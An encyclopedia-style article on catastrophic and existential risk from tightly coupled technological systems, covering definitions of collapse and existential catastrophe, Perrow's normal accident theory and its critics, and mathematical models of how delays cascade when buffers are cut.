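# Catastrophic and existential risk from complex, tightly coupled technological systems

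## What collapse, global catastrophe and existential risk mean

Catastrophic and existential risk from complex, tightly coupled technological systems is the possibility that a failure in the systems modern societies rely on spreads until those societies break down, and that the breakdown kills a large part of humanity or is permanent. These systems include power grids, communications networks, supply chains, financial markets and the software that runs in all of them. They depend on one another. A power grid needs communications to balance supply and demand, the communications network needs electricity, and a supermarket needs both to order food and take payment. Engineers, sociologists, archaeologists and philosophers have each studied parts of the problem using different vocabularies, so words such as "collapse" and "catastrophe" can mean different things in different books.

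### Complex systems, hazards and vulnerability

A complex system's behaviour arises from interactions among its parts, so nobody can predict it from the parts alone. An economy is complex because millions of buyers and sellers react to one another, and the outcome can be a crash that none of them intended. The effect of a disturbance in such a system is sometimes much larger or smaller than the size of the disturbance would suggest. A jet engine, by contrast, is complicated but not complex. It has thousands of parts and takes years to understand, but the parts affect one another in regular ways, and an engineer who knows them can work out what the engine will do.

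Much of this behaviour comes from feedback, in which a system's current state affects its later state. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when withdrawals in a bank run frighten other depositors into withdrawing too. Negative feedback dampens a change, as when a thermostat shuts off the heating in a warm room. The words "positive" and "negative" are mathematical and don't mean good or bad, since negative feedback can also keep a country poor or a bad government in power. Resilience is a system's capacity to absorb a disturbance and reorganise while keeping its essential functions.

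Parts of a system are coupled when one depends on another, and tightly coupled when there is so little slack that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. If a ship is late, a factory that receives components a few hours before it needs them has to stop, while one with three weeks of components in its warehouse can keep running. The stock in the warehouse is a buffer, meaning spare time, stock or capacity that absorbs a disturbance. Where buffers are thin, a failure can more easily start a cascade, in which each failure helps cause the next. The sociologist Charles Perrow based a theory of accidents on tight coupling and interactive complexity, his term for the ways parts can affect one another that designers and operators did not expect. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails, not only some of its parts. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022),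 a paper on worst-case climate change, includes cascades in its definition of systemic risk.

Disaster specialists also split risk into components. In the case of an earthquake, the hazard is the earthquake itself, the event that can set off harm. The weakness of buildings is a vulnerability, a property that determines how much harm the hazard does. Exposure is the presence of those buildings in the earthquake zone. A violent earthquake under an empty desert does almost no damage, and badly built houses far from any fault may stand for a century. Kemp and colleagues list response as a further component, because people's reactions can add to the harm, as when governments meet a food shortage with export bans that raise prices further.

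### Collapse

The most widely used definition of societal collapse comes from archaeology. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter (1988) defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Established" means that the society had held its level of complexity, or had been developing toward it, for more than one or two generations. Tainter therefore excludes the Carolingian Empire, which he regards as a failed attempt at empire building. "Rapid" means a few decades at most, and he calls anything slower or milder weakness or decline. His signs of collapse include less specialisation, central control and trade, less flow of information between a centre and its periphery, and a smaller territory under one government, but deaths are not among them. Tainter treats collapse as a political process that may also ruin the economy or the arts.

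The time limit is hard to apply because the result depends a good deal on when the collapse is taken to have begun. Drumm's Princeton University article, *SPIA Researchers Co-Edit Book With Contributions From Global Scholars*, quotes the historian John Haldon as saying that the Roman Empire took 250 years, or seven to eight generations, to collapse. A process that long would count as decline on Tainter's criteria, yet Tainter treats the Western Roman Empire as one of his main cases of collapse.

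*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, an article on climate ethics, instead defines collapse as a steep decline in a society's capacity to perform essential functions such as providing food, housing and security. After a technological failure, a country whose ministries still met and issued orders, but whose food deliveries had stopped, might have collapsed by this definition well before it had by Tainter's.

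A similar test applies to the world as a whole. Global collapse is a rapid change after which the world system can no longer provide for the material subsistence of most people. This has never happened, so the definition describes a possible future event and isn't based on any historical case.

### Global catastrophe and existential risk

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, and researchers often set the threshold at the death of at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million of the eight billion people now alive. The 10% threshold comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation. The publishers' wording, as quoted by Gizmodo, also includes events that "have a comparable impact", so a catastrophe with fewer deaths could qualify.

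The 10% threshold is arbitrary, as Sundaram and Mani (2025) note in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review of the field, and they treat it as shorthand for scale. A book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković had earlier set a much lower threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. Kemp and colleagues set a higher one. They require the loss of a quarter of humanity together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, because they want a threshold without historical precedent, and they use 10% for what they call global decimation. The choice of threshold determines which events qualify. Sundaram and Mani give 7 million deaths for COVID-19 and an upper estimate of 20 million, which passes the threshold in Bostrom and Ćirković's book but is about a quarter of one per cent of humanity.

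Existential risk concerns the whole future. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts a risk as existential if it could bring an early end to the intelligent life that began on Earth, or could cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" to develop in a desirable way. He distinguishes four ways this could come about:

- Humanity goes extinct early.
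- Humanity survives but stagnates for good, for instance after a collapse from which it never recovers.
- Humanity reaches technological maturity, Bostrom's term for nearly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible, in a form so flawed that little of the possible value follows.
- Humanity reaches that stage in good order and later ruins its prospects.

Bostrom argues that permanence matters far more than the number of deaths, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw it between the two wars, because survivors of the 99% war could have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion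 years, and each lives about a century, the future holds 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10², or 10¹⁶, human lives. The argument assumes that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and that possible future people count too, and some moral philosophers reject both assumptions.

### Four cases

Collapse, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe (the event, where existential risk is the chance of it) overlap without coinciding.

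| Case | Collapse? | Global catastrophe by the 10% mark? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regional collapse followed by recovery | Yes | No | No |
| A lasting worldwide tyranny | No | Not necessarily | Yes, on Bostrom's definition |
| A global collapse without recovery | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes, on Bostrom's definition |
| A pandemic that kills over 10% while institutions survive | No | Yes | Not by itself |

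The fall of the Egyptian Old Kingdom, one of Tainter's historical examples, was a regional collapse. Central rule broke up late in the third millennium BC, and kings from Thebes later reunited the country. The collapse may have been a disaster for the people living through it, but it did no permanent harm to humanity.

A world dictatorship would increase central control and regimentation, whose decline Tainter counts among the signs of collapse. It might also come to power with little bloodshed, as the forum essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out, and so not count as a global catastrophe when measured by deaths. It would be existential because of how long it lasts. To test how strictly to apply this condition, the philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling before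 humanity dies out. The best possible future is still open, so in one sense humanity has kept its potential. But if nearly all the value of the future depends on the regime's fall, about 99% of the expected value is lost. Greaves concludes that the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe, and that expected value is the better measure.

A global collapse without recovery is both a collapse and an existential catastrophe. Greaves describes a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller humanity lives at subsistence level and advanced technological civilisation never returns. Bostrom accepts such an outcome as existential but doubts that it would follow from collapse alone, because one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually. Anyone who proposes a permanent collapse must therefore explain why they would not. Survivors could not tell at first whether the collapse was permanent.

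The Black Death is a rough precedent for a pandemic of the fourth kind. It may have killed nearly one in six people on Earth, compared with at most one in twenty for the 1918 influenza, according to a HuffPost article on the 2016 report. The kingdoms of England and France both survived the Black Death and remained at war with each other.

### The dispute over the definition

Two of the "yes" answers in the table depend on Bostrom's definition, which Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that it ties the study of catastrophe to one group's values and rests on three beliefs: that technology should carry humans into better, posthuman forms of life, that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the far future usually outweigh effects on the present. Few people hold all three. In their sharpest example, humanity lives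 sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's scheme, that future is an existential catastrophe, as is near-term extinction by nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp argue that a vaguer definition has the same problem. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition refers only to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to an unspecified potential. They also ask how large a loss must be, and how likely to be permanent, before it qualifies. They propose studying the causes and probability of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. Kemp and colleagues also call the usual definition ambiguous and not a solid foundation for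 scientific inquiry, but Luke Kemp contributed to both papers, so their views are not fully independent.

Greaves argues for keeping a broad definition. One confined to extinction would be cleaner, but it would leave out permanent tyranny and unrecovered collapse, which worry researchers for the same reason that extinction does. It would not end moral disagreement either, since some philosophers doubt that extinction would be very bad but would still regard a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe. Bostrom concedes that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. He defends it by arguing that people who do not yet know what is worth aiming for have reason to keep their options open, and an existential catastrophe would eliminate those options. Cremer and Kemp reply that someone must still decide which options are worth keeping.

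Greaves's view of collapse is closer to Cremer and Kemp's than the dispute between them suggests. Greaves would use the broad concept to identify the events that matter, then have researchers analyse those events in less value-laden terms. Cremer and Kemp want a similar division of labour. Whether a society collapses, how many people die and whether industry ever returns are questions of fact, but people disagree about whether a permanent life without industry would be a catastrophe.

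### How the research came together

Neither Perrow's 1984 theory of accidents nor Tainter's 1988 book on collapse was about human extinction. Bostrom introduced the term existential risk in 2002. Sundaram and Mani date Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, since closed, to 2005 and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) to 2011. Beard and Torres's (2024) history of the field describes an early phase with a transhumanist outlook, another that grew out of concern for the long-term future, and a third that formed through contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. That contact brought in disaster researchers' interest in vulnerability and systems researchers' interest in cascades. The field remains small. Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents on "existential risk" and 131 on "global catastrophic risk" in the Scopus database up to 2024.

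The Princeton sociologist Miguel Centeno, who had already written on global systemic risk, led a network of sociologists, historians and physicists studying the collapse of past societies. The network produced *How Worlds Collapse* (Routledge, 2023), a volume of 25 chapters. Its theoretical section includes chapters by Centeno and three co-authors on globalisation and fragility, by Tainter on how scholars explain collapse, and by two researchers from the Cambridge centre, Kemp on inequality and Haydn Belfield on recovery and existential risk. Existential risk research also draws on the study of collapse. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023), a chapter in a textbook on existential risk, starts from Tainter's definition of collapse.

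Researchers study coupled technologies in terms of collapse because these technologies would do their harm mainly indirectly. A power grid failure kills few people directly, but it stops water pumps, refrigeration, payments, and deliveries of fuel and food. To cause deaths on the scale of a global catastrophe, a technical failure would have to disable such services for so long, and in so many countries, that most people could no longer get the means to live, which is the definition of global collapse. To be existential, that collapse would also have to be permanent or end in extinction. Past collapses are the nearest evidence of how societies lose the ability to meet basic needs, but most people in those societies were farmers, who could often keep farming after their government fell.

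## Why complex, tightly coupled systems have accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that the way the parts of some technologies fit together is a deeper cause of accidents than the broken parts or human mistakes that investigators usually look for. He argued that better parts and more careful people cannot remove this cause. His argument, which became known as normal accident theory, grew out of his work in 1979 as an adviser to the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

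### Three Mile Island

The reactor heated water in a sealed primary loop, where high pressure kept the water liquid. That water passed its heat to a secondary loop, where feedwater turned to steam and drove a turbine. The secondary loop therefore both made electricity and cooled the reactor.

On 28 March 1979 the main feedwater pump at Three Mile Island failed, according to Marsh's (2023) *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*. The safety system shut down the turbine within two seconds, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group. The primary loop could no longer shed its heat, so its water expanded and the pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 more than normal. A relief valve at the top of the loop then opened, as designed. The reactor also shut down automatically, which cut its output from 97% to under 7%, according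 to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. The remaining heat came from radioactive decay, which operators cannot stop. Emergency feedwater pumps started too, but two valves that should have been open were closed, so no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes.

The relief valve should have closed again once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out of it as steam. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, according to a fact sheet from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The indicator light on the panel responded to the electrical command to close the valve, not to the valve's position.

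No instrument showed how much water covered the core. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the top of the loop. Pockets of steam elsewhere in the loop were pushing water up into the pressurizer while the core ran short, but the operators took the high level to mean that the core was under water. Pumps were by then injecting emergency water at high pressure. The operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure, so they cut the flow back when the core needed more water.

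About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived in the control room worked out what was wrong. More than half of the core melted. Perrow's later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, says that without that insight, all of it could have melted and broken through the containment building. The radioactive releases were small, and the NRC reports no detectable health effects. Marsh puts the cost at $973 million in 2012 dollars.

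Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them, but the four together produced a condition the designers had not imagined, and the obvious remedy made it worse.

### Interactions and coupling

Perrow sorted technologies and organisations by two properties. The first is how their parts interact. On an assembly line, the interactions are linear. A breakdown in the middle stops the line at a point everyone can see, and it does not affect machines near the end in unexpected ways. In a chemical plant, the interactions can be complex. If waste heat from one stage warms an earlier or later one, a fault can spread between them regardless of the order of production. Interactions also tend to be complex when equipment is close together, one component serves several others, or operators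 must infer what is happening from indirect readings.

The second property is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the steps must happen in a fixed order without delay, there is one way to reach the goal, and the only buffers are those designers built in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order or find a substitute. Classifying systems by both properties gives a chart with four cells.

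| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a breach once it starts, but its interactions are linear enough for engineers to understand what went wrong. A university has many unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class. Perrow classifies power grids as linear, although they can black out whole regions. His classification implies that a blackout is more likely to be an ordinary failure that spreads fast than a failure that operators cannot understand as it happens.

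Complex, tightly coupled systems need to be managed in two conflicting ways. When trouble spreads quickly, staff have no time for debate and must carry out a prepared response under central direction, since only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. But when small faults interact in ways no one planned for, the prepared response may be wrong, and the people closest to the equipment need the freedom to investigate and improvise. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at once. He found that risky systems usually had too much central control, which managers prefer anyway. The only solution he could see was extensive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient. Canada's reactors, for example, were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient.

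### What "normal" means

Perrow defines a system accident as one in which several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. He distinguishes it from the far more common component failure accident, in which one failure leads to others along a foreseeable path. He calls system accidents "normal" because the system's structure makes them possible, even if they are very rare.

Rare events become likely over enough time. Suppose each of 100 plants has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a system accident every year, independently of the others. Any one plant would have about a 97% chance of running for 30 years without an accident. Across all 100 plants, however, ten years of operation are 1,000 plant-years, and the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to any risk above zero. Perrow's distinctive claim is that no amount of effort will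 eliminate the risk in complex, tightly coupled systems.

Perrow did not claim that most disasters are system accidents. He reviewed the Challenger space shuttle, the Chernobyl reactor, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, and concluded that none was truly a system accident. In each case designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He blamed such accidents partly on pressure to produce and partly on investigators who find it convenient to blame operators. The 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia fits this description. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) recounts that the company had systematically studied what might go wrong in some parts of its operations but not others.

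An accident also does not have to become a catastrophe. Perrow gives a toll of between 4,000 and 10,000 deaths for Bhopal, and points out that hundreds of chemical plants with the same potential had run for decades. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly but were not, because a disaster on that scale also requires an unfavourable wind, a crowded neighbourhood and no warning. Few workers were on site when a chemical plant exploded at Flixborough in England in 1974, because it was a Saturday. Even the upper figure for Bhopal is about one eighty-thousandth of the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

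Perrow's theory is about single systems, such as a reactor or an aircraft, but he had also worried about a worldwide system accident at the start of the year 2000, when many computers were expected to misread the date. Programmers repaired a great many beforehand, and the failures that still occurred in cash machines, power plants and traffic lights stayed isolated. He concluded that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". However, this was an easy test, because everyone knew the date in advance and was watching for trouble.

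### Organisations with good records

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, which they called high reliability organisations. They observed two US Navy aircraft carriers and the American air traffic control system, among others, and found technical expertise, stable procedures, a high priority on safety and a habit of learning from small problems. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues later described a state of mind common to such organisations, in which people worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide.

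This research offers an answer to Perrow's dilemma. An aircraft carrier runs on a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can abort a landing. Authority is centralized in routine work but moves to the front line when something goes wrong. The crews also duplicate important tasks. For example, at least three people, overseen by a senior officer, control the setting of the arresting gear that stops landing aircraft.

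In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) dispute that other organisations can copy the aircraft carrier practice of letting sailors abort landings. They argue that aborting a landing on a carrier can only make the aircraft safer, and the sea around the ship is usually empty. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come close to hitting aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilots were right to avoid the danger they could see, but they lacked the information to avoid the second aircraft. A nuclear reactor has no simple equivalent of an aborted landing, because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown.

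Another difficulty is that the Berkeley researchers picked organisations with good records and then looked for what they had in common. Without a comparison group, they could not rule out that organisations with bad records had the same habits. The organisations they chose also had unusual advantages. Air traffic control had used much the same technology for 30 years, and a carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Leveson and colleagues found one clear case of an organisation that put safety above everything else, the US Navy's programme to keep submarine hulls watertight. It had gone 45 years without losing a submarine to a hull failure. But the navy cannot go bankrupt, and the programme had few conflicts between safety and other goals because flooding ruins any submarine's mission.

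### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces. His main case was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. According to a 2003 dissertation by Sammarco, a safety engineer, Sagan called nuclear weapons a "tough test" for Perrow's theory. The armed forces had discipline, money and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war, so if good organisation could prevent dangerous surprises anywhere, it should have prevented them there.

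One of Sagan's cases began when a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were already on their way when an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Each precaution made sense separately, but nobody had planned for a sabotage alarm in Minnesota to trigger a launch alarm in Wisconsin.

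Sagan had expected the evidence to favour high reliability theory, but he concluded that it strongly supported Perrow's theory. He added to Perrow's explanation that organisations under uncertainty have limited ability to understand their own situation, and that the groups inside them protect their own interests. According to Perrow's summary of Sagan's findings, training was ineffective, and units often failed to learn from accidents and sometimes drew lessons that made matters worse.

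The record does not settle the dispute, however. No accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion, and Leveson and colleagues observe that a reader could take Sagan's near-accidents as proof of luck or as proof that the defences worked. A near-accident shows that some safeguards failed and at least one did not, but not how likely the last one was to fail too. High reliability theorists had predicted that organisations with so much at stake would learn from their mistakes, so the behaviour Sagan documented inside the organisations is stronger evidence against their view.

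### How redundancy can backfire

Engineers commonly guard against failure with redundancy, meaning spare components or people who can take over if the first ones fail. If a pump has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing when needed, and a second pump fails independently at the same rate, both will fail one time in a million. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent. If 1% of pump failures come from something that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a shared maintenance error, both will fail from these shared causes alone about once in 100,000 demands, ten times the rate calculated for independent pumps. Adding a third or fourth pump exposed to the same causes would hardly reduce this risk.

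Redundancy can encourage people to take a risk they would otherwise refuse. The space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986, had two rubber O-rings sealing a joint in its booster rocket. Because there was a second ring, decision makers believed that the shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch even if the first ring failed, and their confidence contributed to the decision to launch. The first ring then failed, which led the second to fail too.

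Safeguards are also parts of the system, with connections and faults of their own. Each added alarm or valve is something else for operators to understand, and it can interact with the rest of the system. At Three Mile Island, one of the four failures was in a new safety device, and at Volk Field, a sabotage alarm nearly led to the launch of armed aircraft. Sagan's 1996 paper *When Redundancy Backfires* developed this argument and, as Perrow reports it, concluded that redundancies may do more harm than good.

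That goes too far as a general rule. Leveson and colleagues agree that backups cannot correct a faulty design and can make an accident more likely in a complex, tightly coupled system. But they think backups work well against random breakdowns in loosely coupled systems, the kind the Berkeley researchers studied, so the two schools were to some extent describing different systems. Leveson also thinks both schools overlooked simpler ways to lower risk without adding complexity, such as replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one.

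### Leveson's critique

Leveson's main objection to both theories is that they confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. The 1999 crash of the Mars Polar Lander, for example, probably happened without any part failing. When the lander's legs unfolded during descent, they produced a brief electrical signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The fault lay in how the legs and software interacted, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

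Perrow's definition of an accident does not fit such a case, because it requires failures that damage parts of a system and disrupt its output. Leveson and colleagues point out that, by this definition, a plant that killed hundreds of people without damaging itself would not have had an accident. Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, accidents happen when no person or device keeps the whole system within its required limits, often because the controller's picture of the system no longer matches its real state. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators thought the core was under water when it was not.

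She also objects to Perrow's chart. He assigns a single position to a whole industry, although engineers choose how tightly to couple each design. He puts spacecraft in his most dangerous cell, yet their designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors so that there is time to correct a mistake. Leveson thinks Perrow made this error because the American nuclear industry had, for historical reasons, largely built a single basic design. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a related paper by Dulac, Marais and Leveson, describes his theory as "unnecessarily pessimistic" because engineers can often choose looser coupling.

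Leveson and her co-authors add that Perrow's chart does not match the accident record. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous cell but have very few accidents, while manufacturing is in the safest cell even though refineries and chemical plants have many. The manufacturing example is unfair to Perrow, who listed chemical plants separately, in the dangerous cell. The aircraft example is harder to answer. He could reply that he predicted only eventual accidents, but then it is unclear what accident record would count against his theory.

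### Whether the theory can be tested

However long a plant has run without a system accident, one may still happen tomorrow, so no accident-free record can refute the claim that an accident is inevitable. The article *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* takes up this problem. Perrow recognised a related weakness in his chart. He had placed systems on it partly by judgement, and may have called some complex because he knew they had accidents. He wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity", and suggested that others test the scheme on new systems with stricter measurements.

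A weaker version of normal accident theory can be tested. If complexity and tight coupling cause accidents, the more complex and tightly coupled plants in a group of similar plants should have more of them. Frederick Wolf tested this prediction on oil refineries. His 2000 doctoral dissertation, as Sammarco describes it, covered 36 refineries operating between 1992 and 1997. Wolf (2001) noted in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* that there had been very few tests of the theory of any kind since 1984.

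Wolf measured complexity by the number of different states that a refinery could be in. He listed the points where staff monitor or control the process, the quantities they track at each point, such as flow, pressure and temperature, and the number of states that each quantity can take. He then multiplied these numbers together:

C = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₙ

Each Q is the number of possible states of one quantity. Three quantities with four states each give the system 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, states, and a fourth such quantity raises the total to 256. Wolf classed refineries with continuous processes as more tightly coupled than those that work wholly or partly in batches, because a continuous process has a fixed sequence and little slack.

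Refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, fires and explosions. This agrees with Perrow's theory and avoids the circularity of his chart, since Wolf based his scores on equipment rather than accident records. But the support is limited because the index grows with every additional unit, so it partly measures size, and a large refinery has more equipment that can leak or burn. Wolf also counted releases and fires of all kinds, many of which may have resulted from ordinary component failures. Sammarco adds that the index applies only to refineries, so nobody can use it to compare a refinery with an airline.

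Sammarco (2005) attempted a more general measure of complexity for computer-controlled systems in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*. Thirty-two people operated a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting system, with half starting on each version. They rated the complex version harder to predict, observe and use. Sammarco took 15 measures of complexity from diagrams of how the system's inputs and outputs depended on one another, and five of them correlated with the participants' ratings. The experiment supports Perrow's account of why operators get confused, but it could not test whether complexity leads to accidents, because no accident could happen in the simulator.

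Wolf's later work suggests that accidents may depend on an organization's resources as well as its technology. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) reports that, in a sample of 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997, a refinery's resources were related to how often it accidentally released hazardous substances (p = 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship at least that strong about one time in a hundred). A companion study of 70 refineries over the same years, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, found the relationship again after controlling for complexity and coupling. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' decisions under budget pressure as well as from the demands of the process. Two refineries with the same equipment could then differ in slack because one has cut its budget.

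## How delays and failures spread through connected networks

Wolf's refinery studies suggest that budget cuts, as well as design, can leave a plant without slack. Slack can also disappear from a whole railway, supply chain or power system, where thousands of parts belong to different organisations and nobody sees every connection. Researchers can't cause a national blackout as an experiment, so they study how delays and failures spread on this scale mainly with mathematical models and simulations.

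How far a cascade spreads depends on R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. When R is below 1, the cascade dies out. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (Bouchaud, 2024) gives its average size as 1/(1 − R) failures, which is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. When R is above 1, some cascades still die out early, but others spread through the whole system. R can rise when buffers are thin or when networks that would otherwise fail separately depend on each other.

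### A model of delays

Suppose a train cannot leave until two other trains have arrived with its crew and its connecting passengers, and the timetable allows a buffer of 12 minutes. One train arrives 4 minutes late and the other 15 minutes late. The buffer absorbs the first delay and all but 3 minutes of the second. If a door fault then holds the waiting train for another 5 minutes, it leaves 8 minutes late, and the same calculation applies to the trains that depend on it.

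Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*, turned this into a general rule:

τ(t) = max(0, M − B) + ε

Here τ(t) is the delay of one part of the system at step t, M is the longest delay among its K inputs at the previous step, B is the buffer, and ε is a new random delay that arises in the part itself. The parts can also be flights, or firms that wait for components. A firm's buffer is its stock, measured by how long it could keep producing without deliveries. To solve the equation, Moran and colleagues assumed a very large system in which every part has the same buffer and draws its K inputs at random at each step. They also assumed that the random delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and longer ones increasingly rare.

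The solution has a critical buffer, B_c. With larger buffers, delays settle at a stable level. With smaller ones, the average delay grows by B_c − B at every step, without limit. The critical buffer satisfies

B_c × exp(1 − B_c) = 1/K

where the unit is the average random delay and B_c is the solution that is at least 1.

The same condition follows from considering very long delays. Suppose the chance of a delay longer than τ falls off as exp(−ατ), for some positive α. Taking the worst of K inputs makes a very long delay about K times as likely. The buffer then multiplies its likelihood by exp(−αB), and the new random delay multiplies it by 1/(1 − α). Delays are stable only if K × exp(−αB)/(1 − α) equals 1 for some α. The minimum of this expression is K × B × exp(1 − B), at α = 1 − 1/B. If this minimum is above 1, long delays become more common at every step, so the critical buffer is the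 value of B that makes it exactly 1.

With one input, B_c is 1, so the buffer only has to match the average random delay. With two inputs, it is about 2.68, because the longer of two delays is usually above average. If the average random delay is 5 minutes, the threshold for two inputs is about 13.4 minutes. A 12-minute buffer is more than twice the average random delay but still 1.4 minutes too short, so the average delay grows by about 1.4 minutes per step, or 14 minutes over ten steps. Five inputs would raise the threshold to about 20 minutes and ten inputs to about 24, so the first few dependencies raise it the most.

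A buffer slightly above the threshold can still allow long periods of delay. In one simulation with 10,000 parts and seven inputs each, the buffer was less than 0.2% above the threshold. Delays still built up into what Moran and colleagues call an avalanche, a period in which the average delay stays larger than the buffer. The system took 24,582 steps to recover by itself. The exact threshold also depends on the system's size. With five inputs per part, it was 3.67 average delays in simulations of 10,000 parts, compared with a theoretical 3.99 for an infinitely large system.

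Moran and colleagues tested the model on records of real face-to-face contacts among high school pupils and among office workers, because detailed data on firms' suppliers and stocks are scarce and often proprietary. They treated each meeting as an event that inherits the worst delay of the people who join it, and simulated how delays would spread. Both data sets had a critical buffer, although it was lower than in comparable artificial networks and delays grew more gradually below it. A threshold therefore does not require the basic model's simplified pattern of connections. Because the delays were simulated, the test provides little evidence about whether an actual railway or supply chain has a threshold, or where it would be.

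The model also leaves out most of what people do about delays, such as cancelling trains, rerouting crews or switching suppliers. A railway that closes overnight can clear most of its delays before morning. Growth "without limit" therefore means growth until someone intervenes or the schedule ends. On the other hand, the buffer in the model stays the same size, while a firm's stock shrinks with each late delivery.

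### Why operators cut their buffers

Buffers cost money every day but help only when something goes wrong. Standby crews draw wages, stock takes up warehouse space, and longer stops at stations reduce the number of trains that can run. Moran, Pijpers and colleagues (2023) argue in *Temporal criticality in socio-technical systems* that competition and long periods without trouble lead operators to see such safeguards as waste.

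The delay model helps explain why the first cuts to a buffer seem harmless. In the earlier example, with two inputs and an average random delay of 5 minutes, reducing the buffer from 20 minutes to 15 raises the average delay only from roughly 5.2 minutes to 5.9. A manager could reasonably conclude that the old buffer was too large and cut another 3 minutes. This second cut is smaller, but it takes the buffer below the threshold, and delays start to accumulate.

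No single manager can easily see the threshold coming, because it depends on the number of connections and on everyone's buffers. A dispatcher who shortens the connection time at one station sees the savings there, but many of the resulting delays occur elsewhere. Bouchaud describes a cycle in which operators keep cutting buffers until a major breakdown, regulators then impose larger ones, and the cutting later resumes. The economist Hyman Minsky described a similar cycle in finance, where banks press for looser safeguards after years of calm.

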